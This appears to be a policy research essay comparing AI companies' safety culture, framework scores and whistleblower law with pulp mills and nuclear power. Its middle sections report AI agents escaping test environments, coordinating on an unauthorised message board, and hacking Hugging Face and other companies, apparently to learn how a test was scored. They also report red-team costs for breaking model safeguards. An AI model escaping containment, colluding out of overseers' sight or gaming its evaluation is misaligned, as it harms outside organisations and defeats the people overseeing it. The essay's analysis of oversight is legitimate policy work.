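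Public disputes probably understate how often staff succeed, because they are disproportionately cases in which private persuasion had already failed. If an employee persuades the policy team to drop a bad position before anyone outside hears of it, there is no letter, resignation or news story to find.

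## Do companies with a stronger safety culture comply better?

Pulp mills whose managers took the environment more seriously polluted less, even under similar rules. Nobody has shown the same for AI companies. Researchers have graded what these companies publish about safety but have not measured internal culture separately from conduct. AI companies also have only a short record under binding rules.

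### Attitudes and pollution at fourteen pulp mills

*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) compared 14 pulp mills in British Columbia, Australia, New Zealand and the American states of Washington and Georgia. Pulp mills suit such a study because many use the same technology, and regulators make them measure and report what they discharge into the water.

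The researchers interviewed the environmental manager at every mill and spoke to regulators about ten of them. They asked for detailed stories about particular problems because they learned more from managers' past decisions than from general statements of concern. They then rated each mill's management style on a scale from "environmental laggard" to "true believer". A mill scored higher if its managers actively looked for environmental information, responded to regulators and neighbours, and built precautions into routines such as training and self-audits. The researchers finished the ratings before analysing the pollution figures, so a clean record could not improve a mill's rating.

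None of the mills was a laggard. The table shows average discharges in 1998 and 1999 for the other four styles.

| Management style | Organic pollution (kg per day) | Suspended solids (kg per day) | Chlorinated compounds (kg per ton of pulp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True believer | 1,288 | 4,510 | 0.44 |
| Environmental strategist | 2,304 | 3,439 | 0.46 |
| Committed complier | 3,607 | 6,155 | 0.57 |
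| Reluctant complier | 4,726 | 7,212 | Not given |

The correlation between management style and performance was 0.76 for organic pollution, 0.66 for solids and 0.57 for chlorinated compounds. Style therefore accounts for about 58 per cent of the differences in organic pollution, far more than fear of catastrophe has explained in any survey of AI researchers. Better equipment explains part of the link, but daily care seems to have mattered too. Among the seven American mills with records of chemical spills, the true believers had none, while the committed compliers averaged 3.5 a year.

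Regulators' style, by contrast, predicted little about how well mills performed. American officials imposed more penalties than officials elsewhere, but American mills were as likely to be in the worse half of the sample as in the better half.

These correlations are uncertain because the sample is small. With 12 mills, the true correlation for organic pollution could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.9, and the correlation for chlorinated compounds, based on nine mills, could be zero. The researchers had also picked three mills for their excellent reputation, so they knew something about those mills before rating them. Profitability may also explain part of the link. Companies with higher profit margins in the early 1990s tended to have both more ambitious managers and cleaner mills by the end of the decade. However, two mills that had struggled financially throughout the 1990s were true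 believers with good or excellent records.

Nearly all the mills were obeying the law. Those in the United States and Canada discharged on average 38 per cent of the organic pollution that their permits allowed. Management style therefore predicted how far a mill went beyond the rules, not whether it followed them. The rules themselves had probably reduced pollution more than management style did. Across the industry, organic pollution per ton of pulp fell by 90 per cent between 1959 and 1988, and *Shades of Green*, the researchers' book about the same mills, describes tightening standards as crucial to the improvement. AI companies face new and fairly mild laws, so their culture may so far have less legal pressure to build on.

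Pressure from neighbours mattered too. Two of the mills were in Washington state, under the same regulators. One was in a large city, where several environmental groups watched it closely, and the other was in a remote town where it was the main employer. The city mill discharged about a quarter as much organic pollution, although its owner was smaller and had less money. When one of its pipes burst, its environmental manager phoned the regulators and then the community. But pressure didn't work everywhere. A New Zealand mill responded to a Greenpeace campaign with court injunctions and a media campaign of its own, and had the worst record in the sample for organic pollution and solids.

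*Environmental Performance of Canadian Pulp and Paper Plants* also found that senior management's involvement and employees' environmental education were important to a plant's environmental performance. Managers saw government and the public, rather than investors or customers, as their main sources of pressure.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

A whole industry's culture can change after an accident, as happened in the nuclear industry. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year because they realised that another accident at any plant could destroy public support for all of them. Joseph Rees studied the institute in his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute's inspectors visited and graded plants, and chief executives learned each other's grades at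 private meetings, where a bad grade was embarrassing.

Rees argued that this pressure helped to replace a culture in which managers had run reactors much like coal plants. But the institute criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. Serious change came only after the federal regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987. Peer pressure seems to have worked partly because the regulator could shut plants down. Rees's evidence that culture caused the improvement is weaker than the pulp study's, because federal rules also became stricter after the accident and every plant experienced both changes.

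Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply lessons from Three Mile Island, the Challenger space shuttle and other disasters to AI. They argue that people inside the organisations involved usually knew about the hazards, but that rushed work, bad incentives and a reluctance to hear bad news kept anyone from acting. They also argue that concern about existential risk from AI distracts from how accidents arise in real organisations.

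That criticism is too sweeping, because some of the people most worried about extinction also work on ordinary containment and monitoring. But there is a weak point in the idea that fear of catastrophe makes a company careful, since engineers could worry about superintelligence for years and still leave a test environment badly monitored over a weekend.

### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that a company's written policies are poor evidence of how it behaves. She studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination without specifying how employers should prevent it. Many created equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Some of these changed who got hired and promoted, but others changed very little. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges had nevertheless come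 to treat the offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment, so employers had partly decided what the law required.

SB 53 carries a similar risk because each company writes its own framework. Staff who settle for a vague framework aren't necessarily cynical. Kroll and colleagues describe how people can come to treat risk-management activities as an end in themselves and lose sight of whether those activities reduce any risk.

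Volkswagen is the extreme case. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Unlike most of the employers Edelman studied, Volkswagen committed deliberate fraud, but anyone who looked only at the test results would have concluded that it was complying. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the cheating by measuring exhaust from the cars on the road.

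Studies of AI companies mostly lack such a measurement, and researchers have mainly graded documents instead. To match the pulp study, they would have to rate each company's culture through interviews or an anonymous staff survey, then compare the ratings with failures that every company had to report in the same way, such as escapes from test environments.

### What companies write in their safety frameworks

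The most detailed of these assessments covers twelve companies that published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each framework against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from zero, if the company had not mentioned the subject, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

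Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 of the United Arab Emirates (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and Nvidia (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). G42's third place needs caution because SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, had helped write its framework. A company that adopted the best commitment any company made on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have promised much more by copying commitments others had already made.

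One criterion was risk culture, meaning whether a company makes awareness of risk part of everyday work. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on it. Nvidia scored highest, at 75 per cent, because it promised to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early signs of danger and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50 per cent for compulsory training in information security. xAI also scored 50 per cent, partly because it said it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

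These scores only measure what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company got credit for drills if its framework mentioned them, whether or not it held any, so Nvidia would have earned its 75 per cent even if it had never held one. Drills that a framework left out earned nothing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of xAI, whose framework promised to share test results. The company then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and test results.

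Companies with high marks for risk culture did not have much better frameworks either. The three companies with the highest culture marks averaged 22 per cent overall, and the other nine averaged 18. Nvidia had the highest culture mark but scored below the median overall. Even a larger gap would have been weak evidence of a link, because there were only twelve companies and the culture mark is part of the total.

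### Promises to the White House

An older set of promises gives a slightly better view of what companies did. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

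The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI led with 83, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple was last with 13. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of them published nothing that counted towards that score.

Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what companies disclosed, so a secretive company with excellent security would have scored badly. Several companies also passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated images and sound only because they made no models that generate them. The researchers could not tell how much any company had changed because of its promise, since many would have tested their models anyway.

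One indicator, whether a company gives its trust and safety teams resources or the authority to deal with risks, comes close to measuring culture. Only Google and Inflection, a much smaller developer, passed. On the other 29 indicators, these two averaged about 55 per cent, almost the same as the other 14 companies. The audit therefore shows no sign of a link between culture and compliance, though two companies are far too few to rule one out. OpenAI and Anthropic kept more of their promises than any other company, as far as the public record showed, but they did not publish enough evidence that their safety teams had such resources or authority.

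### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers test results, incidents and lobbying as well as documents. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including questionnaire answers from five of them. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero).

No company did well, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+ (2.66 points). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) received a C, and Meta a D+ (1.32). The Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) received a D−. xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) failed. The experts criticised companies across the industry for reassuring the public while behaving differently, and named leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI in particular.

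Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has the strictest rules. As with the pulp mills, strict local rules did not guarantee good performance, though the AI Office could not yet punish anyone when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Mistral's leaders also play down catastrophic risk, as Meta's have done. This would support a link between concern and conduct, but the index does not measure conduct alone.

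The overall grades reward companies for signing the EU Code of Practice, endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, their lobbying on safety laws, and having a strategy against existential risk. A company whose leaders fear extinction and support regulation will therefore tend to score well even before graders consider how it treats its models. Using the overall grade to show that such companies behave better would be circular.

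The risk assessment grades are more useful because the experts based them on tests the companies had carried out, not on promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The overall grades follow the same order, so the overall ranking does not seem to come only from what companies say.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four models under identical conditions, and estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300.

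Google's result shows that a company's written plans can be a poor guide to how well its safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues had scored Google DeepMind's plans to prevent misuse at 40 per cent, level with Anthropic's and OpenAI's and the highest score any company received. The documents and the tests date from different years, and FAR.AI tested one model per company, so Google may have had a weak release. Even so, nobody could have used the scores for the plans to predict which safeguards would hold.

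### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the most serious known failure at a frontier AI company. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

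The attack came weeks after the Future of Life Institute had finished collecting evidence for an index that ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The index's experts had praised the company's broad range of tests and its use of outside testers. They had also advised it to assess the dangers of internal use before deploying a model widely within the company. OpenAI's skill at finding out what its models could do did not ensure that it could contain them during the tests.

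*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked companies. The two companies with the best overall grades had two of the best-known containment failures. The grades may be worthless, but there are other explanations. Both companies train some of the most capable models, which are harder to contain, and companies that monitor their agents closely will discover more escapes.

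Counting incidents is therefore a poor way to compare companies. Suppose one company detects 80 escapes in a million test runs and another detects five in a thousand. The first has sixteen times as many incidents, but the second's rate is more than sixty times higher. If the second company also misses half of its escapes, the real gap is even larger. Kagan and colleagues could compare mills because regulators required every mill to measure the same pollutants. No AI regulator yet collects and publishes equivalent figures.

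### Accusations under the new laws

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied this, and no court or regulator appears to have upheld the accusation. Such disputes are hard to settle because, as Stelling and colleagues note, it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Comparing companies by their proven breaches could therefore make those with vague frameworks look better than those with precise ones.

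The only steps reported in Europe so far are requests for information, and no regulator or court appears to have proved a breach of the EU rules.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face the "predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

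Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he considers risky. Such an order could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions. The similar incidents at Anthropic support part of his defence by showing that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they do not refute the allegation that OpenAI overlooked earlier escapes.

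California makes the same causal claim in its complaint as Kagan and colleagues do in the pulp study. But the researchers assessed attitudes before looking at pollution, whereas California infers a bad culture from the attack. If investigators call the culture reckless at every company that has an accident, culture will appear to explain every accident. Evidence from before July, such as engineers' warnings about the test environment and managers' replies, would be more convincing.

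The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI behaved afterwards. Bonta says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. How openly a company deals with officials after a failure is a good indicator of its safety culture, as it was for the mill whose manager phoned the regulators about a burst pipe. A court may eventually decide which description is accurate.

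### Pauses in training and weaker promises

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said its frontier training now ran without live internet access and its strongest models continually tested the containment. It said it had also built a system that could stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are changes in conduct, although the evidence for them comes from OpenAI.

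Companies' written promises had meanwhile weakened. Anthropic's May 2025 framework committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Stelling and colleagues say the new version, issued in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Even the older version let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival had built an equally dangerous model without them.

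The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and that some companies now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting alternative in place.

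Culture doesn't explain well why four such different companies made the same change. Anthropic's leaders fear catastrophe and Meta's have dismissed that fear, yet both companies retreated. Competition is a better explanation, although Amodei's belief that AI is safer with a careful company in the lead could explain why Anthropic retreated.

The law may also have contributed. SB 53 made frameworks enforceable in January 2026, which gave lawyers a reason to remove any promise a company might later break. But Anthropic had published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025. If that is the document that binds it under SB 53, fear of a fine explains little about why it changed its older policy two months later.

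In November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training. Anyone who had judged the company by its framework would have expected it to become less willing to stop, and at least on this occasion they would have been wrong.

### Does stated concern match conduct?

The next table compares the leaders' warnings with the four assessments. Only FAR.AI's test measures results alone.

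| Company | Leaders on extinction | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | 2023 promises, scored by Wang and colleagues | Grade from the Future of Life Institute | Safeguards in FAR.AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warned | 34% | 80% | C+ | Held |
| OpenAI | Warned, but calmer by 2025 | 33% | 83% | C | Held |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis warned; Google's Pichai stresses the risk of missing out | 20% | 77% (Google) | C | Broke for under $300 |
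| Meta | Dismissed the risk | 21% | 67% | D+ | Not tested |
| xAI | Musk warned | 16% | Did not take part | F | Broke for under $300 |

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders warned of extinction, rank first or second in every column of scores. xAI is an exception. Musk has warned about AI for longer than any of the other leaders, but his company has the worst score of the five in every assessment that covered it, except FAR.AI's test, where it tied with Google. The institute's experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

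xAI and Meta also show that a company's position on a rule can be a bad guide to its practice. In 2025 xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU Code, while Meta refused to sign any of it. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's experts ranked Meta well above xAI, even though the index gives credit for signing. This is only one pair of companies, but it is the clearest test available, and support for the rule did not go with better conduct.

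Anthropic's and OpenAI's high scores could reflect size and experience as much as beliefs about safety. Both have tested frontier models for years and employ many safety researchers, whereas xAI was founded in 2023. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that helps companies meet such commitments. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The six included Microsoft and Amazon, so companies can score well without being known for fearing that AI could cause human extinction.

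### Does legal threat explain the changes better?

Legal pressure explains the timing of many safety documents. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. All five responded regardless of what their leaders believed, but the institute also found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. These gaps are consistent with symbolic compliance, but also with an honest first attempt in a young field.

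It is less clear that the threat of legal action caused OpenAI's pauses. In June, before the attack, Florida sued the company and Altman, accusing OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). OpenAI did not announce a pause in training then, although that suit concerned a product on the market, not models under test. Both pauses came before California sued, so California's suit itself cannot have caused them.

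The prospect of a lawsuit might have led OpenAI to halt training of its most capable models for eleven days. Fifteen states were demanding answers about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the EU had just gained the power to impose large fines. A company in that position would want to show restraint even if nobody there feared for humanity. The maximum fine under SB 53 is far too small to explain the halt, but a European fine or an order to surrender profits could be large enough.

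The second pause followed a new escape rather than a new legal demand, which suggests that OpenAI was responding at least partly to the danger. But a purely commercial company would also stop training if it thought its models might attack another customer or supplier, so the pause doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's culture had improved.

A fair test would compare OpenAI with a company that had a similar incident and faced the same laws but had a different culture. Anthropic comes closest, and it too delayed training after its agents hacked other companies. California has not included Anthropic in the suit, so a company can evidently slow down without being sued. But Anthropic had reason to fear being sued too, and it might have delayed for safety reasons regardless of the law.

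California's case may produce better evidence than any of the audits. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents in the case, those could show who knew that the test environment was weak, what managers did about it, and whether the people who ordered the pauses were more worried about the models or about the attorney general.

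## Can employees enforce the rules from inside?

Employees of frontier AI companies can now report their employer to a regulator with some legal protection, but no public record shows that any has done so under the new laws. Many of the best-known warnings have gone to executives, journalists or outside safety researchers instead. American law gives little protection to people who speak to journalists or outside researchers.

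### What regulators cannot see

Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot see how the company tested it before release, what its unreleased models do, or which warnings its managers set aside. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details about all the times it knew it had lost control of its agents.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Sam Altman from twenty House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. When OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar in August, it did not mention the employees' warnings.

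A regulator who had heard the same warning could have asked about monitoring before the attack. A tip also makes formal powers more useful. An investigator who knows the date of a particular meeting can ask for its minutes instead of demanding every relevant document, a request that may produce many blog posts.

Better monitoring could make regulators less dependent on staff, but only if regulators receive the alerts. OpenAI said in October that its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach in a replay of the Hugging Face attack. Those alerts go to the company, as the two employees' reports did.

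### From exit agreements to legal protection

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its exit agreement, which included a promise never to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, and that the company backed down after press coverage. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but such a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

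In late May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. About two weeks later, 13 current and former staff of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Hill, they wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They also thought ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate, because those laws cover illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were still legal.

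The timing suggests the exit agreements had held some of them back, since their beliefs about AI are unlikely to have changed much in two weeks. The publicity around Kokotajlo may also have encouraged them. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all those who still worked at OpenAI, so current staff evidently still didn't feel safe after the agreements ended. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

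The signatories of the Right to Warn letter asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

Two of them supported SB 1047 that August, two days after OpenAI opposed it. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Governor Newsom that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely and honestly. They alleged that the company had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the alleged breach by using the model.

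SB 1047 would have protected staff who warned California's attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic complained that these protections were too broad, which suggests that a company can favour a safety law and still be wary of letting staff enforce it. Newsom vetoed the bill, but SB 53 brought back a version of the protections a year later.

### A report under SB 53

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco checks whether a frontier company's models can escape their test environments. She learns that the company skipped a test its published framework promises.

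SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer qualifies. She may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The skipped test is a breach, so she doesn't have to show that it put anyone in danger. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't need proof.

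Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the law's limits make it "all but unusable for whistleblowers", partly because it sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). This threshold is an obstacle for someone reporting a danger, but it does not apply to someone reporting a breach of the law.

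However, a vague framework weakens the right to report a breach. If the company has promised to test its models "as appropriate", skipping a test may not be a breach.

The engineer can go to her manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Luskin notes that SB 53 does not make clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

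SB 53 also requires a company with revenue above $500 million to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the report and its response with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. If the two OpenAI employees had used such a channel, the company's directors should have learned of their warning within about three months, but SB 53 would not have required the directors to slow the tests down.

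The engineer can take her report to the attorney general, who can sue the company for up to $1 million per violation and may pass the report to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. SB 53 sets no deadline for him to reply and exempts the report from public records requests, so she might never learn what he did with it.

The company might then fire her. If she sues, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have fired her anyway. Before the trial, she can ask a judge for a temporary order against the company, and the judge must consider whether refusing would discourage her colleagues from using their rights. She can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins, but Luskin points out that the law does not explicitly provide for back pay or damages.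 It also permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

A product designer who heard about the skipped test would not be a covered employee under SB 53. But an older California law protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager, and METR (2026) explains that this includes breaches of SB 53. The designer would have no protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. SB 53's clause leaves out contractors and outside auditors, and it does not protect covered employees who take their evidence to the press.

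Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify, and Luskin notes that it covers contractors.

### A report in Europe

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch explain in their guide to the directive that it protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. All of these people can report to the company, to a national authority or to both at once. The directive also covers attempts to defeat a law's purpose while obeying its wording, so it could help staff who suspect that their company's compliance is only symbolic.

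The AI Office opened its own whistleblowing channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model's developer can submit documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It then has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to report what it has done.

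If the office takes up a report, it can demand documents, examine the model, order the company to reduce the risk and impose a fine, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A whistleblower who gets no adequate response may go public and keep the directive's protection, and one who reasonably believes the danger is imminent may do so immediately. If the company acts against the whistleblower, it must prove that its action had nothing to do with the report. A dismissed employee can get the job back with full pay for the time lost.

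These protections apply only if EU law governs the working relationship, and most people who train frontier models for American companies work in the United States. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), notes that an employee in California can use the AI Office's channel but gets no European protection against retaliation. AIWI, which supports insiders who want to report and advised the office on the channel, says that three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying details. An employee in the United States therefore depends mainly on staying anonymous, which is difficult if the report describes a meeting that only four people attended.

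The EU Code of Practice may help a little. Kodama and Chen quote its signatories' commitment not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, whether by firing them, demoting them or making their work unpleasant. An employee in California probably could not sue if a company broke this commitment, but could report it to the AI Office.

Koivula and Koch also say it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This could be a serious gap, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

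| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff in California who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authority, manager, colleague with authority to investigate |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees in California | Any suspected breach of the law | Government agency, manager, colleague with authority to investigate |
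| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents; employees in general if they report a breach | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53, plus the state's emergency agency; possibly the press for breaches |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Anyone whose working relationship comes under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities, and in some cases the public |

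### Has anyone used these routes?

Neither California nor the AI Office appears to have published how many reports it has received. From January 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature and governor anonymised information about staff reports every year.

A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies behave well or that their staff are afraid to speak up. A high number isn't necessarily a bad sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch found that American companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer major lawsuits and smaller government fines. Staff at those companies may have trusted the system enough to use it, giving managers a chance to fix problems early.

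There is little evidence on whether staff at AI companies know and trust their employers' reporting channels. AIWI surveyed insiders at frontier AI companies in 2025 and quoted one who wanted a channel where "you could feel certain" that sharing information was authorised. Another thought a dedicated channel would make whistleblowing seem more normal. These comments suggest that some staff were unsure what they were allowed to do, but they don't show how many.

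Some former employees say OpenAI punished them for speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were not a reason. SB 53 had just taken effect, but it probably would not have helped her, because the catastrophic risks it covers do not include a chatbot that harms children.

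OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni that autumn. According to Constantin, the company checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules while they helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that Balesni consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

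Even if their account is accurate, they may have no claim as whistleblowers. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI as saying that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private organisations or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. This view is reasonable because details of a company's infrastructure could help someone steal a model, and a private group may be bad at keeping them secret.

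Safety researchers may need outside advice to know whether a problem is worth reporting. The Right to Warn letter asked for an independent expert organisation partly for this purpose, but SB 53 did not provide one. AIWI offers a partial substitute by letting insiders ask experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), argues that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. The company fired three researchers two days after signing the White House Accord, which promises outside auditing. The commentary comes from people who campaign for whistleblowers, and OpenAI denies the firings were about safety concerns, but the timing could still make staff warier of talking to outside evaluators.

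### What makes employees report in other industries

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of the cases that the companies did not disclose themselves, more than auditors or the SEC. About four in five of the employees whose names became known said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

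Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The SEC also pays whistleblowers, usually between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties in large cases. Koivula and Koch report that the SEC's programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010.

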